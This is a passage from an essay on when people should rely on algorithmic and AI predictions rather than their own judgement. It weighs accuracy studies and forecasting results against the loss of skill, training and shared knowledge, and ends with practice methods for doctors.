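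If a doctor estimates every patient's risk herself because she finds the work fulfilling, any value in the achievement goes to her, but the disadvantages fall largely on other people. Suppose a program is exactly as accurate as she is. If making the estimates herself takes ten minutes longer per patient and she sees 18 patients a day, she spends three hours a day that she could have given to people on the waiting list. If the program is more accurate, as it often is in practice, some of her patients also get a worse estimate.

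People sometimes pay for other people's effort. Danaher and Nyholm mention a company that finishes every piece of its furniture with hand-drawn artwork, and its customers may like knowing that a person made it. A patient could feel the same way about a diagnosis, and nothing would be wrong with a clinic that offered human diagnoses to people who wanted them. But most patients go to a doctor to get better. They have reason to pay for extra work that makes their treatment safer or keeps the doctor able to notice mistakes, but not for work that is merely difficult.

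## When to rely on the prediction and how to keep understanding

Patients go to a doctor to get better, so they have good reason to want the most accurate prediction available, whoever or whatever makes it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that the expert's judgement often isn't the most accurate.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had compared experts with simple formulas at tasks such as predicting which prisoners would reoffend on parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly every study. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas can predict better than experts. In one of his examples, a combination of applicants' test scores, grades and college quality predicted their success in graduate school better than the admissions committee had. Somebody still had to know which facts mattered, but one person can work that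 out for thousands of users.

William Grove and four colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they also had information from interviews, perhaps because they gave vivid impressions more weight than duller facts that predicted better.

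Many of these formulas were simple enough for their users to follow. The research therefore gives people reason to trust a calculation over their own judgement, but not to prefer one they can't follow.

### Forecasting world events

Elections and company results are harder to reduce to a formula, because few past cases closely resemble the next one. Until recently, skilled people forecast them much better than AI did. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared the two since 2024 by giving the same questions to a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI programs, or bots. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The table shows how far ahead the professionals finished, using figures from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

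| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The last two leads could easily be due to chance. In spring, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by wider margins. These results are for the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. Among individual forecasters, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

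In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported similar results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that in its client work it hadn't found AI to be as good, though its sample was small.

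AI is also much cheaper. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He thinks the remaining challenges include conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. What-if questions like this one can test a person's understanding, and a forecast of the crash alone doesn't answer them, however accurate it is.

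### A rule for one person

Meehl also described a case in which people should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are rare, but anyone can see that he will probably stay at home.

Someone who always relies on the formula may become worse at the cases it can't handle. To decide whether relying on it is still worthwhile, a doctor with a risk program would need five figures:

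- *q*, the share of patients the program can't handle
- *p*, the program's accuracy on its other patients
- *h*, a practised doctor's accuracy on those other patients
- *a*, a practised doctor's accuracy on the patients the program can't handle
- *b*, an unpractised doctor's accuracy on the patients the program can't handle

A doctor who relies on the program uses its answers for ordinary patients and handles the rest herself, out of practice. She is right in (1 − *q*)*p* + *qb* of all cases. A doctor who never uses the program is right in (1 − *q*)*h* + *qa*. Relying on the program therefore produces more right answers when

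(1 − *q*)(*p* − *h*) > *q*(*a* − *b*)

The left side is the program's benefit for ordinary patients, and the right side is the harm from lack of practice in hard cases.

As an invented example, suppose that *p* is 0.9, *h* is 0.8, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.5. The program adds 10 percentage points on ordinary patients, and lack of practice subtracts 20 points on hard ones. Relying on the program is better if there are more than two ordinary patients for each hard one, which means *q* is below one third.

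Mistakes about unusual patients may do more harm. If each one is ten times as bad as a mistake about an ordinary patient, the right side of the inequality is ten times as large. Ordinary patients must then outnumber unusual ones by more than 20 to 1, so *q* must be below about 4.8 per cent.

The doctor could also use the program for most ordinary patients and handle some herself to stay in practice. The next table compares her options for 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are hard. A mistake counts as 1 for an ordinary patient and 10 for a hard one.

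| What the doctor does | Mistakes on 980 ordinary patients | Mistakes on 20 hard patients | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the program for all ordinary patients | 98 | 10 | 198 |
| Never uses the program | 196 | 6 | 256 |
| Handles 98 ordinary patients herself | 108 | 6 | 168 |
| Handles 400 ordinary patients herself | 138 | 6 | 198 |

Using the program for every ordinary patient is better than never using it, but handling one ordinary patient in ten herself is better still, if that fully preserves her skill. She makes one extra mistake for every ten ordinary patients she handles herself, but staying in practice prevents four mistakes on hard patients, which count as much as 40 mistakes on ordinary ones. She therefore breaks even when she handles 400 ordinary patients herself, or about 41 per cent of them. If practice preserved only half of the skill she would otherwise lose, she would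 break even at 200.

Practice becomes less worthwhile as programs improve. Suppose the program becomes 99 per cent accurate on ordinary patients and only two patients in 1,000 are hard. The doctor should then handle at most 21 ordinary patients herself. If she needs more than that to keep her skill, she has no reason to keep it for the sake of accuracy alone. This is a numerical example of Hila's concern that reliable systems remove people's incentive to understand things for themselves.

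The Metaculus results suggest a different case, in which a program and a professional are equally accurate on ordinary questions. Then *p* − *h* is zero, so relying on the program can't produce more right answers, though it can still save a great deal of time and money.

None of the studies in medicine, aviation or accounting described earlier provides all five figures, and the gap between *a* and *b* is especially uncertain. That gap also depends on the person's career stage. A trainee who relies on the program might go without a skill for 30 years, while a doctor who retires next year has little time to lose hers. The rule counts understanding only when it leads to more right answers, so it leaves out any reasons that decision-makers owe the people they make decisions about, and any value understanding has for its own sake.

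### Telling which cases are hard

These calculations assume that the doctor can recognise the hard patients. Someone who knew only the pneumonia model's accuracy would not have recognised patients with asthma as hard, because the model rated them low-risk.

Suppose the program is wrong about all 20 hard patients. A practised doctor recognises ten of them as hard and is right about seven, which leaves 13 mistakes. An unpractised doctor recognises only two and is right about one, which leaves 19. Practice now prevents six mistakes rather than four. But if neither doctor recognises any hard patients, both accept the program's answers and make all 20 mistakes. Practice then helps only with the hard patients a doctor happens to handle herself.

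Understanding is probably most useful for recognising when a program will fail, and this ability may matter more than being able to do the program's job. A doctor can realise that a new arthritis drug might make a program's estimate of cancer risk wrong, even if the doctor can't estimate that risk as accurately as the program usually does.

In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote that experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, so they do worse than they would by always following it. In the example, if the doctor mistook 100 ordinary patients for hard cases, she would make about ten extra mistakes.

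She could guard against this by overruling the program only when she can name a fact it leaves out and explain why that fact changes the answer. A broken leg passes this test, but a feeling that the patient looks healthy doesn't. Even with a good reason, she can be wrong, because a program that uses only a mammogram may already detect a gene's effect on the breast tissue. She should therefore keep a record of her decisions and check how often she was right to overrule the program.

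### Costs that fall on other people

The rule compares the results of one doctor's decisions, so it doesn't count the trainees she might have taught or the knowledge she might have shared. Economists have recently modeled these losses.

Much of what experts know is hard to put into words, and novices learn it by working beside them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, assumes that each novice becomes as skilled as the expert who trained them. Suppose an outstanding lawyer trains four novices. Machines then take over half the routine work, so she needs only two, and the other two find jobs with a mediocre lawyer who couldn't afford novices before. The same number of novices have jobs and more work gets done, but the next generation will have two outstanding lawyers instead of four.

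The novices would gain from paying to stay with the better lawyer, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. They can offer only their labour, which the machines have made less valuable. But if automation saves the outstanding lawyer enough supervision time, she may take on more cases and train more novices than before.

Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the harmful effect better. Several studies have found weaker employment among junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI. But this doesn't show where those workers went or what they learned there. Tacit knowledge also includes practical skills, like the baseball player's ability to catch a fly ball, so losing some of it wouldn't always mean losing understanding.

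Experts may also stop finding it worthwhile to train anyone. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They show that if the ratio of the first to the second is above *e* (about 2.72), careers will be at least as profitable as before AI. Below *e*, this is not guaranteed, and further advances in AI could make training collapse.

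For example, suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $900 of work an hour, and a novice who can just beat AI produces $300. The ratio is 3, so the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $450 to beat it, while the trained lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2. But if AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $1,350 an hour, the ratio is 3 again.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) discusses possible remedies. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or the government could subsidise their training. Rayo would prefer universities to teach general principles that would let graduates start work at a level above AI's. This would make understanding more important in education, but getting graduates to that level becomes harder as AI improves.

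### Could shared knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most alarming model. In this model, good decisions require general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who work hard on a case learn about it and also add a little to shared general knowledge. They have no private reason to add to it, because each person's contribution is tiny and benefits other people. When AI supplies the knowledge of the case, people put in less effort and so add less to general knowledge.

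Shared knowledge also goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear. In the model, the stock of general knowledge changes as follows, where the figure of 100 is invented and sets an upper limit on the stock:

next year's stock = 1 ÷ [1/100 + 1/(this year's stock + new contributions)]

If the stock is 50 and people contribute 50 a year, it stays at 50. If AI leads them to contribute only 25, the stock falls to 43 the next year and eventually settles at about 39.

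In the full model, a fall in the stock of general knowledge can lead to further falls. General knowledge makes effort on particular cases more rewarding, so when the stock shrinks, people have less reason to work hard and contribute even less to it. The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 4, a small stock of knowledge can shrink to nothing.

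This is because when a very small stock of shared knowledge halves, maintaining what is left takes only a quarter as much effort as before. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, so the stock can recover. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking. When the elasticity is above 4, sufficiently accurate AI causes this collapse however much knowledge people started with. Below 4, the collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge, and beyond some point it makes people worse off overall.

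An elasticity of 4 is much higher than economists usually find for how working hours respond to pay. People might cut back more sharply on learning than on work, but Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how strongly effort responds. Kallel and El Louadi also object to the model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that some general knowledge then survives even the worst outcome. The extension seems more realistic than the basic model, because AI has already produced new mathematics that people can build on.

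The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is useless to someone with no general knowledge, and this assumption matters more for the argument about understanding. It may be true of a test result that a doctor has to interpret. But a patient who takes the right tablet gets better even if she has no idea how it works. The model therefore fits finished decisions less well than advice that people have to interpret, and people increasingly ask AI for finished decisions.

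There is some evidence that people are contributing less. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company websites. Programmers may also have used the time they saved to solve harder problems and share the solutions.

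The most striking policy based on the model is to make AI less accurate on purpose. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), governments would first suspend the use of AI agents until people had rebuilt enough shared knowledge, then permanently limit the agents' accuracy. A cancer detection program limited in this way would miss some tumours that a better version could find. Patients whose tumours were missed could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence than a model whose main figure is unknown.

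Sharing knowledge more widely is a policy with fewer drawbacks. In the model, it always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely. A hospital could publish the cases in which its doctors rightly overruled a program and explain how they knew it was wrong, so that each doctor's effort would help many others. Professions can also require a minimum amount of training, which stops effort from falling too far.

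### Thinking first and asking later

A doctor can keep practising prediction without letting her own estimate decide a patient's care. If she writes down her estimate before looking at the program's answer, and then follows the program, the patient gets the more accurate prediction and the only drawback is the time it takes. The limit of 41 per cent applies only when her own estimate decides the care.

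It is less clear how much she would learn, because people in Gajos and Mamykina's study learned little when they answered before seeing an AI's recommendation. Thinking first had other benefits in a study Pillay describes, in which researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto asked people to analyse documents and make a critical argument. When people had enough time, those who used AI from the start did worse, partly because they remembered less and settled too soon on the AI's way of framing the problem. Those who thought first considered opposing views more deeply. But when time was short, using AI from the start improved the results. Requiring people to always think first could therefore do harm in an emergency.

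Designers can also build systems that prompt people to think before they accept a suggestion. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three such designs, known as cognitive forcing, with 199 people making decisions about food. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw its suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy thinking hard, so the people who most need help may get less of it.

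People who follow wrong advice less often don't necessarily understand more. Buçinca and colleagues later tried to choose the kind of help that would improve both people's decisions and their learning. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, learning improved less consistently than decisions did.

### Practising without the system

Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned more when the researchers corrected their answers and explained the corrections. A hospital could do the same using the records of former patients. Doctors would estimate each patient's risk from the file, then find out what happened and read an explanation of the main factors. They wouldn't have to wait five years for the result, and no patient's care would depend on their answers. The hospital could also include a high proportion of unusual cases, which a doctor might otherwise see only once or twice a year.

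Regular practice can preserve at least some rarely used skills. In a trial published in 2019, Robert Anderson and colleagues compared hospital staff who practised resuscitation every month with others who practised every three, six or twelve months. After a year, those who had practised monthly were the most likely to perform it excellently. Resuscitation is mainly a physical skill, though, and the trial doesn't show how often people must practise to keep their understanding of a subject.

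Pilots' experience suggests that what people practise matters. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. But the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had more trouble with navigation than with hand flying, and earlier training on instrument failures didn't seem to help them with new ones. So practice should include reasoning as well as routine operation, and the problems should vary enough that people can't solve them from memory.

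Designers could also let people work on the same problem as an AI while the organisation uses the AI's result. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* calls this a parallel learning workflow, but illustrates its approach with invented cases instead of testing it on real users. The idea would suit mathematicians who want to work through a proof that a computer has already checked. They could take as long as they liked while other people used the theorem.

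All these exercises take time. If a doctor sees 18 patients a day and estimates the risk for one in ten of them, at ten minutes each, she spends an average of 18 minutes a day on it. A busy doctor will be tempted to skip the exercise, especially if she dislikes it and the program is usually right. The Finnish accountants had a guide to their software's calculations but rarely opened it. Employers who want their staff to practise will probably have to set aside paid time for it.

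Hospitals should also check that the practice works. A hospital could randomly assign some doctors to monthly practice sessions with old records and give the others the same time for ordinary work. After a year, all the doctors would answer questions without the program about how a patient's risk would change if their history were different, and would try to spot the patients the program had misjudged. If the groups did equally well, the hospital could stop the sessions and spend the time on patients.
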